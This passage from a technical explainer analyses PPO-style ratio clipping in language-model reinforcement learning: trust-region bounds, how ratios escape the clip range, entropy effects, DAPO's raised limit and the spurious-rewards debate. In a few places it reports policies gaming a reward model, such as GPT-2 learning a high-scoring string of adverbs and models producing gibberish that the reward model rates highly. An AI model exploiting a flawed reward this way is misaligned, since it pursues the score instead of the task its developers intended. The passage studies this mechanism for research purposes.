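Ratio clipping addresses a problem with taking several gradient steps on the same texts, which developers do because sampling is slow. Lambert notes that reasoning models can need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer, which makes generating text the main bottleneck. But as the policy changes, the old texts become less representative of what it would write now, and further steps can lower the average reward even though calculations on those texts show a gain.

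### How old samples mislead

Suppose a text has two sentences, and each contains the word "amazing" with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The reward is 1 if the word appears exactly once and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The optimiser reweights the sampled choices by their probability ratios to predict the average reward at a different probability. The prediction adds up the effect of changing each sentence as if the other stayed the same. The table compares it with the actual average reward at that probability.

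| New probability of "amazing" in each sentence | Predicted change in average reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | +0.56 | −0.42 |

In the sampled texts, the other sentence usually lacked the word, so adding it usually helped. Once the policy uses the word in most sentences, adding it usually creates a repetition. An optimiser that maximised the prediction would push the probability towards 1, where every text repeats the word and earns no reward. New texts sampled at 0.5 would have shown that raising the probability further would gain nothing.

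### How far a policy can safely move

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far a policy can move before such predictions become unreliable. Earlier work had shown that any sufficiently small step that improves the prediction also improves the true average reward, but not how small the step must be. Kakade and Langford answered this in 2002 for policies formed by mixing two others, and Schulman and colleagues extended the answer to all policies that choose actions at random. The resulting algorithm is called TRPO.

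Their formula is for tasks that can go on forever, in which later rewards count for less. Training on texts normally uses no such discount, and without one the formula's penalty becomes infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a version for texts of at most T tokens. If μ is the sampling policy and π the updated one, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

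The left-hand side is the true change in average reward. The first term on the right is the change predicted from the old texts:

$$L'_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y)\sum_t\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - 1\right)\right]$$

The second term is an upper limit on how far the prediction can overstate the gain. Here ξ is the largest absolute reward any text can get, and D_max is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token probabilities, over every possible beginning of a text. The error comes from changes at different positions acting together. A text of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of positions, so the limit grows roughly with the square of the length.

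If the right-hand side is positive, the updated policy is guaranteed to be better than the sampling policy. For small moves, the predicted gain grows in proportion to the distance, while the possible error grows with the distance squared. A small enough step is therefore guaranteed to improve the policy, provided it goes in a direction that increases the predicted gain. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the prediction to be reliable.

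In the "amazing" example, each choice counts as one token, so T is 2 and the possible error is 4 × D_max². Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 has a predicted gain of 0.08 and a possible error of 0.04, so the gain must be at least 0.04. The actual gain is 0.06. For a move from 0.3 to 0.5, the predicted gain and the possible error are both 0.16, so no gain is guaranteed, even though 0.5 is the best probability.

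The bound is much more conservative for longer texts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted gain can't exceed T × D_max, so the right-hand side can be positive only if D_max is below 1/(2(T − 1)). For texts of 1,000 tokens, that limit is about 0.0005, which means no next-token distribution could move by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues also give a bound whose penalty grows more slowly with length. The penalty is 4ξ times the total variation summed over all positions, averaged over texts from the sampling policy. The predicted gain can't exceed 2ξ times the same quantity, so this bound only limits how much worse the policy can get and can't guarantee an improvement.

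Schulman and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own bound, writing that the penalty it prescribes would make the steps very small. TRPO instead maximises the predicted reward while keeping the average KL divergence from the sampling policy below a limit that the user chooses. This gives up the strict guarantee, but performance still tended to improve steadily in tests on simulated robots and Atari games.

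### The clipped objective

TRPO needs second-order information, roughly how the KL divergence curves as the parameters change, which is hard to compute for very large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that takes only a few lines of code:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\Big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right]$$

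Here r_t is a sampled token's probability ratio, A_t is its advantage, and ε is typically 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer limit. The objective is the average over all sampled tokens.

Inside the range the two expressions in the formula are equal, and PPO does the same as an ordinary policy gradient with the ratio as a weight. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it:

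| Current probability | Ratio | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Below 0.8 | Training raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Training raises the probability | Training lowers the probability |
| Above 0.12 | Above 1.2 | No gradient | Training lowers the probability |

With an advantage of +1, the token contributes 1.1 to the objective at a probability of 0.11 and 1.2 at 0.12. Above 0.12, the contribution stays at 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token has no effect on the update. With an advantage of −1, the contribution rises from −1 to −0.8 as the probability falls to 0.08, and stays at −0.8 if the probability falls further.

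Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped expressions ensures that clipping never blocks a move back towards a token's old probability. For example, updates to other tokens might lower a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.07 even though its advantage is +1. The clipped expression would then be constant at 0.8 and give no gradient to raise the probability. The unclipped expression is 0.7, which is smaller, so the objective uses it and training can raise the probability again.

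*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out that the formula does not limit the update in one case, when a token has a negative advantage and a ratio above 1. The strength of the update is proportional to the ratio, so if the token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.50, a penalty counts five times as much as it did at the start. The paper argues that GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO, because its answer-wide advantages can heavily penalise a useful token in a wrong answer. Some software adds a second limit for this case, and Lambert lists one that the training library verl sets at a ratio of 3 by default.

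Clipping also reduces noise. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) lists this purpose alongside keeping the policy close to the old one. If a rewarded token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, its ratio is 50. Without clipping, one chance sample of that token would count as much as 50 tokens whose probabilities hadn't changed.

The range is only loosely connected to the bound, and the value of 0.2 for ε comes from experiments. If every token in the vocabulary kept a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation could be as high as 0.1, 200 times the 0.0005 calculated above for texts of 1,000 tokens. Clipping also doesn't enforce the range. According to OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization*, this form of PPO has no constraint and only removes the incentive to move further from the sampling policy. The policy can still end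 up too far away, so the tutorial's code stops updating on a batch once the average KL divergence between the two policies passes a threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.05.

### Why clipping does nothing on the first step

On the first gradient step of a round, the policy hasn't moved yet, so every token's ratio is 1, which is inside the clipping range, and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the size of this step. If the step raises a rewarded token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, clipping doesn't reduce that increase and only keeps the token from adding to later steps.

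Clipping has no effect when training takes one step per batch. The earlier calculation in which "blue" rose from 0.333 to 0.926 in five rounds used one step per round, so clipping would not change any number in that table. Lambert says that developers who take one step per batch can omit the clipping code, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the same simplification when it derives GRPO's gradient. According to a summary of Lambert's chapter by the publisher Manning, clipping often has little effect in typical language-model training with one step per batch, and the KL penalty dominates.

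Many runs take more than one gradient step per batch. Ziegler and colleagues took four when they trained GPT-2, so clipping could affect the last three.

Ratios can differ from 1 at the first step if the training and inference software compute different probabilities for the same token. Suppose the inference software, which generates the text, gives a token a probability of 0.08, and the training software, which computes the gradients, gives it 0.10. If the system uses the first figure as the old probability, the ratio starts at 1.25. Clipping then stops a reward from raising this token's probability, even though the policy hasn't changed. Some systems avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, so that every ratio starts at 1.

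Stale data has a similar effect. Many systems save time by generating text while training continues, so a batch may come from a policy that is several updates old. The ratios then reflect real changes in the policy, and clipping can matter from the first step. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that plain REINFORCE collapsed in experiments with stale data, while versions with clipping did not.

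### A limit that moves with the policy

At the end of each round, the updated policy becomes the new sampling policy, as shown in the last line of the loop in Schulman and colleagues' pseudocode for PPO. Every ratio returns to 1, and the clipping range for the next round is based on the new probabilities. A token that has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 can therefore rise to 0.144 in the next round.

The changes compound. The table shows how far a token that starts at 0.001 can get if its probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in every round:

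| Rounds | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 0.237 |
| 35 | 0.591 |

After 35 rounds, the policy generates the token more than half the time, and the ratio has never left the permitted range. Once the token's probability reaches about 0.833, the upper limit has no effect, because multiplying the probability by 1.2 would take it above 1. A sensible word's probability can also fall from 0.5 to below 0.001 in 28 rounds if it drops by a fifth each round.

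Real training rarely changes a token's probability this fast, but small changes add up. Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 runs lasted about 1,950 rounds, enough for a token's probability to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 by growing 0.32 per cent per round. The ratio at the end of each round would be only about 1.003, so a policy can change completely without triggering clipping.

The range also applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole text can change much more than that of a single token. If all 24 tokens of a text become 1.2 times as probable, the text becomes about 80 times as probable. The nonsense string in the earlier example started with a probability of 10^-12. If it consisted of 24 equally probable tokens and appeared in every batch, it could become almost certain within seven rounds. The main obstacle to this is that the policy would almost never sample the string, which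 has nothing to do with clipping.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses theoretically how the total probability of bad answers changes under GRPO, using an idealised model where sampling noise averages out. In this model, when the steps are much smaller than the clipping range, neither clipping nor weighting by ratios alters the main term in the rate of change, so clipping barely affects even the speed of training.

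Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but does not determine where it ends up. Slower change helps when fresh samples would correct a mistake. In the "amazing" example, a policy that raises the word's probability by a factor of 1.2 per round goes from 0.30 to 0.36, 0.43 and then about 0.5. The next batch shows that using the word more often no longer helps, so the policy stays near the best value instead of repeating the word in every text.

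Suppose the reward is the share of sentences that contain "amazing". In every new batch, responses with more of these sentences score higher, so the policy's probability of using the word can rise from 0.3 to nearly 1 in seven rounds, even with clipping on. Similarly, if a reward model gives gibberish a high score, fresh samples of gibberish also get high scores. Sampling again can't correct an error in the reward, although it does correct errors that come from old data.

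### What clipping was meant to do

Schulman and colleagues wanted to take several gradient steps on the same data, but reported that doing so with the ordinary policy gradient often leads to "destructively large policy updates". OpenAI also stressed in its announcement of PPO that policy-gradient methods are sensitive to step size.

The PPO paper compares several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds for each. It scales the scores on each task so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

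| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty, best adaptive setting | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, best fixed setting | 0.72 |

The score without clipping is below zero because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which the trained policy did much worse than a random one. Clipping was designed to prevent this kind of breakdown. The KL penalties in this comparison measured distance from the sampling policy, so their anchor also moved every round. They differ from the penalty that keeps a language model near its reference model.

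Schulman and colleagues claimed that PPO matches the stability and reliability of trust-region methods, is much simpler to implement and performs better overall. In their tests on 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but another algorithm, ACER, scored highest at the end of training in 28, while PPO did so in 19. The policies for the robot tasks were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. None of the tasks involved language or a reward model trained on human preferences, so we can't tell from these results whether clipping keeps text readable.

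Later teaching material made broader claims. Codefinity's online course *PPO Basics for LLM Fine-tuning* says that PPO prevents updates large enough to destabilise a model or "collapse its language generation ability". 1Cademy's exercise *Diagnosing Training Instability in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes a team whose model degenerates into repetitive, nonsensical text under a simple update rule that aggressively maximises reward, and presents PPO as the remedy. Bergmann's explainer for IBM, *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, warns that a model trained without guardrails may produce gibberish to game the reward model. The explainer then describes PPO as more stable because it limits how much the policy can change in each iteration.

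A single oversized update can ruin a policy's ability to write coherent text. The damaged policy then fills the next batch with gibberish, and if all of it scores badly, the batch contains few good examples to learn from. Clipping makes this less likely when training takes several steps per batch. But a model can also learn to produce gibberish because the reward model scores it highly, and this can happen through many small updates despite clipping, as it did when GPT-2 learned to produce its string of adverbs.

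Bergmann's description of the algorithm also makes clipping seem stronger than it is. In PPO, the "old" policy is the one that generated the samples, but the explainer treats it as a frozen copy of the initial model (and inverts the ratio, putting the old probability on top). If PPO worked that way, the range of 0.8 to 1.2 would apply to the whole of training, and there would never be any gain from raising a token's probability from 0.001 to more than about 0.0012. That would be a powerful safeguard against gibberish, but it would also prevent most useful learning. In actual PPO, keeping the model near its frozen copy takes a KL penalty.

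## Where clipping departs from a true trust region

A true trust region limits how far the policy's whole next-token distribution can move from the sampling policy. Clipping approximates this limit with less computation, but it doesn't keep probability ratios inside the clipping range. It also uses the probability ratio of one sampled token to measure a change across the whole vocabulary, and it shifts the policy's entropy even when the rewards are random.

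### How a token gets past the limit

Clipping does not strictly bound a token's ratio, although papers often describe it that way. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), for example, describes it as enforcing a trust region in which no token's ratio is more than ε away from 1. The formula only makes a rewarded token's part of the objective flat beyond the limit, so the best parameters according to the clipped objective may lie outside the trust region, as Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*. Past the limit, the token's own part of the objective no longer raises its probability, but nothing brings the probability back down, and other influences can still raise it further.

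One such force is the rest of the batch. All tokens share the model's weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can raise a similar token's probability elsewhere. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, worked out when this makes a violation worse. Take a token that has already passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours. A small step along the gradient of the whole objective moves its ratio further out if

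$$\left\langle \nabla L^{\text{CLIP}},\, \nabla r_t \right\rangle A_t > 0$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. So the violation grows whenever the whole batch moves the parameters in roughly the direction this token alone would have moved them. Wang and colleagues found that the condition held in 25 to 45 per cent of a million samples from simulated control tasks, depending on the task.

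Momentum can also carry a ratio past the clipping limit, because most optimisers add part of their previous movement to each new step. Suppose an optimiser keeps 90 per cent of that movement, and a token's ratio is rising by 0.05 per step when it reaches the limit of 1.2. Even if the gradient then fell to zero, the ratio would rise by another 0.045, 0.041 and 0.036 over the next three steps, to about 1.32.

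Clipping has no effect on the first step of a round, so a single large step can also overshoot. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues stress in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the size of this step depends on the optimiser's settings and the steepness of the objective, and that the step can take the policy arbitrarily far.

Updates from the rest of the batch may be especially likely to push repetitive text further past the clipping limit. If a rewarded answer contains the same phrase thirty times, the copies appear in similar contexts. Copies whose ratios are still below 1.2 keep raising the phrase's probability, and this is likely to raise the probability of copies already past the limit too. This is an inference from the mechanism, which was demonstrated in experiments on simulated robots, not language models.

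### How far ratios go in practice

In Wang and colleagues' robot tasks, the clipping range was 0.8 to 1.2, but the largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task. On three tasks, more than 30 per cent of ratios were outside the range at the end of a round. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot called Ant with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, the best of the ranges they tried. The ratios ran from 0.007 to 4.48 even though the learning rate fell steadily during training, and they spread further with more passes over each batch.

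Sun and colleagues also prove that clipping would produce a trust region if it really bounded the ratios. If every possible action had a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, the total variation could not exceed 0.1. For ratios between 0.007 and 4.48, their formula gives a limit of 3.48, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1.

The minimum in PPO's formula lets an action recover after updates to other actions have pushed it out of the clipping range in the wrong direction. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the minimum but kept the clipping, and training failed on every task. This suggests that updates to some tokens or actions strongly affect the probabilities of others.

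The main defence of clipping is that a few extreme ratios don't imply a large overall change in the policy. Engstrom and colleagues measured both on a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. The same happened under TRPO, even though it constrains the average KL divergence directly. Engstrom and colleagues still doubt that clipping alone keeps the KL divergence small. They ran PPO with and without a set of implementation details, such as a falling learning rate and rescaled rewards. Both versions used the same clipped objective, but the KL divergence drifted upwards throughout training in one, and peaked halfway and then fell in the other.

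Wang and colleagues, however, found that when they widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on all their tasks. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO without clipping often earned about as much reward as PPO with it. Their settings may explain the difference. They searched for the best settings for the unclipped version, which gave policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those for standard PPO. Clipping does limit how far the policy moves, but taking smaller steps can have much the same effect.

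Language models probably exceed the limit by less, because robot training typically makes about ten passes over each batch and language-model training makes far fewer. In Hugging Face's rerun of the penalised GPT-2 training, the ratios only just left the range. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping usually affects fewer than 1 per cent of tokens in GRPO training, but that figure doesn't measure how far those tokens' ratios went outside the range.

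Even a few violations matter in theory. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the trust-region guarantee for language models depends on whichever next-token distribution in a text has moved furthest from the old policy. Setting a token's gradient to zero doesn't move that distribution back, so the guarantee remains broken. The paper proposes excluding the entire answer from the update.

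### One token for a whole vocabulary

Qi and colleagues point out that clipping uses the ratio from a single draw, whereas total variation is half the ratio's average distance from 1 over all possible draws. In the earlier example with "blue", "grey" and "green", one draw gives a good estimate. The total variation is 0.2, and half the ratio's distance from 1 is 0.20 for "blue", 0.17 for "grey" and 0.25 for "green".

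In a language model, one token often has nearly all the probability and tens of thousands of others have almost none. A single ratio can then be very misleading. Qi and colleagues compare two changes, shown here with the resulting divergences if all other tokens keep their relative proportions:

| Token's probability | Ratio | Outside 0.8–1.2? | Total variation | KL(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.036 nats |
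| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 | 0.43 nats |

Clipping intervenes in the first case and lets the second pass, though the second moves 19 times as much probability.

The first row also shows how noisy the estimate is. If the policy draws the rare token, the estimate (half the ratio's distance from 1) is 49.5, or 5,000 times the true total variation. If it draws any other token, the estimate is 0.005, half the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but clipping acts on each draw separately.

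The change in the second row could badly damage a text. Suppose an answer has 20 positions where only one token makes sense. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99 each time, it gets all 20 right in 82 per cent of attempts. If each probability falls to 0.80, it gets all 20 right in about 1 per cent of attempts, yet each token's ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clipping range.

Clipping also doesn't check tokens that the policy didn't draw. Suppose it drew "blue", and the update leaves "blue" at 0.5 but raises "grey" from 0.3 to 0.4999 and lowers "green" from 0.2 to 0.0001. The ratio for "blue" is 1, but the total variation is 0.2 and the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the updated one is 1.37 nats. The KL divergence grows without limit as the updated probability of "green" approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove this in general for three or more actions. Sun and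 colleagues' bound doesn't contradict this result, because the bound requires limits on every action's ratio. In text generation, the same preceding text rarely occurs twice in a batch, so at most positions clipping checks only one token in the vocabulary.

Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping restricts updates to rare tokens too much, which slows learning, and updates to likely tokens too little, which risks instability. They propose using an estimate of the divergence to decide when to clip.

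The tight limit on rare tokens does offer some protection against gibberish, though. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of 0.0001 and happens to be rewarded in one batch. If its probability can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per round, it needs 26 rounds to reach 0.01, and the fresh samples in each round may show that the reward was a fluke. A limit of 0.05 on total variation would allow the whole increase in one round. But the ratio limit slows useful rare tokens just as much, and fresh samples won't correct the problem if the reward model consistently gives the nonsense high scores.

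### Why the upper limit can't prevent near-certainty

An upper clipping limit of 1.2 has no effect on a token whose probability is already above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so training can push that probability towards 1 without any clipping. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *BandPO*, a paper on clipping limits that vary with the token's probability.

| Old probability | Probability at which the ratio reaches 1.2 |
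|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.83 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (impossible) |

No fixed clipping limit ε suits both low-probability and high-probability tokens. Li and colleagues consider a token with a probability of 0.08 that ought to rise by about 0.4. To allow that in one round, ε would have to be about 5. For a token with a probability of 0.8, the same ε would permit a rise of 4.0, although the probability can rise by at most 0.2.

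Tokens in an established loop are usually above the threshold. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the chance of one more copy is 35 per cent, and the chance of 50 more is practically zero. If training raises each token's probability to 0.999, the chance of 50 more rises to the 61 per cent calculated earlier. Each token's ratio is only 1.11, so training can turn a loop that would have ended almost at once into one that fills the page without any ratio leaving the clipping range.

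Clipping's upper limit restrains the token that would end a loop, but not the tokens that continue it. If the ending token has a probability of 0.001 and the policy draws it in a well-rewarded answer, clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability further once it reaches 0.0012.

The factor 1 − p in the logit update slows the rise to certainty by shrinking the changes as a token's probability nears 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore usually takes many updates, with or without clipping. The lower clipping limit hardly matters in a near-certain loop, since a penalty could lower a token's probability from 0.999 to about 0.80 before clipping stopped it.

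### How each limit shifts entropy

Clipping systematically cancels some updates and keeps others. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that this pushes entropy in a predictable direction.

As described earlier, rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, and penalising one lowers it. Unlikely tokens also cross a clipping limit most easily, because a small change in their probability is a large change in their ratio. The upper limit cancels further rewards for tokens whose probability has already risen past it. This mostly removes updates that would have raised entropy, so entropy ends up lower than in unclipped training. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it cancels further penalties for tokens whose probability has already fallen past it, and those updates would mostly have lowered entropy.

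Random rewards isolate this effect. If the advantage has nothing to do with the token and is positive as often as negative, the rewards and penalties cancel on average, and without clipping entropy shouldn't change, apart from second-order effects. With clipping, Park and colleagues derive an expected change of

$$\Delta H \approx c\left[P_{\text{low}}\left(\bar S - S_{\text{low}}\right) - P_{\text{high}}\left(\bar S - S_{\text{high}}\right)\right]$$

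Here c is a positive constant that grows with the step size and the typical size of the advantages. P_low is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower limit, and P_high is the probability that its ratio is above the upper limit. S is the quantity p(H + ln p) from the earlier entropy formula, which is large for likely tokens. S̄ is its average over all tokens, and S_low and S_high are its averages over the tokens beyond each limit. If the tokens beyond both limits are unlikely, both terms in round brackets are positive, and the two limits have opposite effects.

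The theorem guarantees these signs only when one token dominates the distribution. The top token's probability must be above 0.83, so that the token can't cross the upper limit itself. Another condition is stricter and requires a probability of about 0.987 for small steps and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Most positions exceeded that when Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics. The top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and 86 per cent after 360 steps. But the effect depends on the distribution being concentrated. When they gave random rewards to a newly initialised model, whose distribution was nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

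The proof also assumes that each logit is a separate parameter and covers only a single simple step. To test the result in a real network, Park and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model one ordinary GRPO update. They then made four copies of the model, including the optimiser's stored momentum, and gave each the same second update with no limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016, so with both on, entropy fell by about 0.0009 nats more than without clipping. That difference is tiny, but it comes from one update, and training takes thousands of updates.

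Full training runs gave the same result. With random rewards and the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. This happened in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and adding a KL penalty did not change the pattern. With real rewards for correct answers, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

Real rewards can also lower entropy. In the runs that used them, entropy fell even when Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, a combination that had raised entropy under random rewards. This fits the earlier finding that a model tends to be more confident in its better answers, so rewarding those answers concentrates the policy. The experiments did not measure repetition, but a more certain policy is more likely to stay in a loop once it enters one, so the drop in entropy caused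 by clipping at its usual settings probably makes loops slightly more likely.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

Engineers ran into this problem before the theorem existed. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Entropy fell quickly under ordinary PPO and GRPO, and the 16 answers to some questions became almost identical. The team took 16 gradient steps per batch, so clipping had many chances to take effect.

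The DAPO team suspected that the upper clipping limit was holding back unlikely tokens. With the limit at 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping cancels the reward for any further increase, while one at 0.9 can rise freely. Their logs supported this, since the tokens held back by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28. They kept the lower limit at 0.8 because, they argued, loosening it would let penalties drive unlikely tokens to zero and narrow the range of answers. A theorem by Park and colleagues is consistent with both choices.

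A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds over many rounds. A rare token that reached the limit 20 times in a row would become 38 times as probable with the old limit and 139 times with the new one. With the change, entropy stayed higher and the sampled answers became more varied. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 36 to 38 per cent when the team added this change, one of several that together took it from 30 to 50 per cent.

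The higher limit only weakens the bias, because the limit still scales with each token's probability. It also lowers the dividing line from 0.83 to 0.78, so even more tokens can approach certainty without reaching the limit. A test that doesn't scale with probability seems to preserve more variety. In Wang and colleagues' control tasks, versions of PPO that used the KL divergence to determine when to clip kept entropy markedly higher than versions that used the ratio.

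The DAPO team saw gibberish and repeated words in many of the longest answers despite clipping, and blamed the way GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. A token in a 20,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token answer, so penalties barely discourage nonsense in very long answers. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch the same weight, which the team says made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier.

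### Can clipping explain gains from random rewards?

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, reported that a model can improve even when its rewards are random and so contain no information about the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test.

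Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to the upper limit. Because the limit is proportional, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in a round, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Training with clipping would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems in a style resembling computer code, and strengthening this style would raise accuracy if it tends to produce right answers.

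Other researchers suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

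Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, published in December 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with Shao and colleagues' settings, several times with clipping and several times without. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping, which should not have happened if clipping were the source of the gains. In some runs with clipping, accuracy declined.

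They also calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. The correction may push in a consistent direction, in which case it can outweigh the much larger noise over enough steps.

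The researchers think only strong models can benefit from random rewards. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, much stronger than the Llama models that had failed to improve, gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The Llama result suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen models. The gains could still depend on familiarity with the test, because the researchers say that both of the models behind the distilled Llama also show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

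The theory behind this explanation is less convincing. Chen and colleagues calculate how much less total advantage correct answers receive under random rewards than under accurate ones. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which for 16 answers is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss is therefore smaller for strong models. But n(G − n)/G is also the correct answers' total advantage under accurate rewards, so their expected advantage under random rewards is always zero. The calculation can explain why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but not why those models improve.

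Park and colleagues suggest that training on random rewards mainly lowers entropy, and that this changes how the model reasons. But entropy fell in all three model families they tested, while Shao and colleagues saw clear gains only in Qwen. In Chen and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose both when entropy fell and when it increased. Lower entropy may help a model whose most likely answers are already right, but it can't fully explain the gains.

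*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The runs without clipping make the case for it as the main cause look weak. They also show that clipping helps keep training stable. Without it, the distilled Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

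The two groups broadly agree on entropy. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits the exception mentioned earlier, that in a choice between two tokens, random updates can raise average entropy once one token's probability exceeds about 0.82.

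## What happens when clipping is removed, loosened or replaced

Some researchers have removed clipping from language-model training without harming the results. Others removed it and saw training collapse, and several runs have collapsed with clipping on. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far the policy had moved from the one that generated the texts and in whether the advantages had the correct sign. Almost all of these experiments measured reward, accuracy or length, and very few checked the text for loops or gibberish.

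### Preference training with little to clip

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, examined how much of PPO is necessary for training a pretrained language model. Using scores from a reward model, they trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users helpfully and harmlessly. In every combination of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average.

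They then trained a Llama model with clipping switched off, and the reward curve hardly changed. When they also dropped the probability ratio, which turns PPO into an ordinary policy gradient, the reward rose slightly. They argue that PPO was built for policies that start out random and change sharply, whereas a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. It therefore changes slowly from one round to the next, and clipping has little effect.

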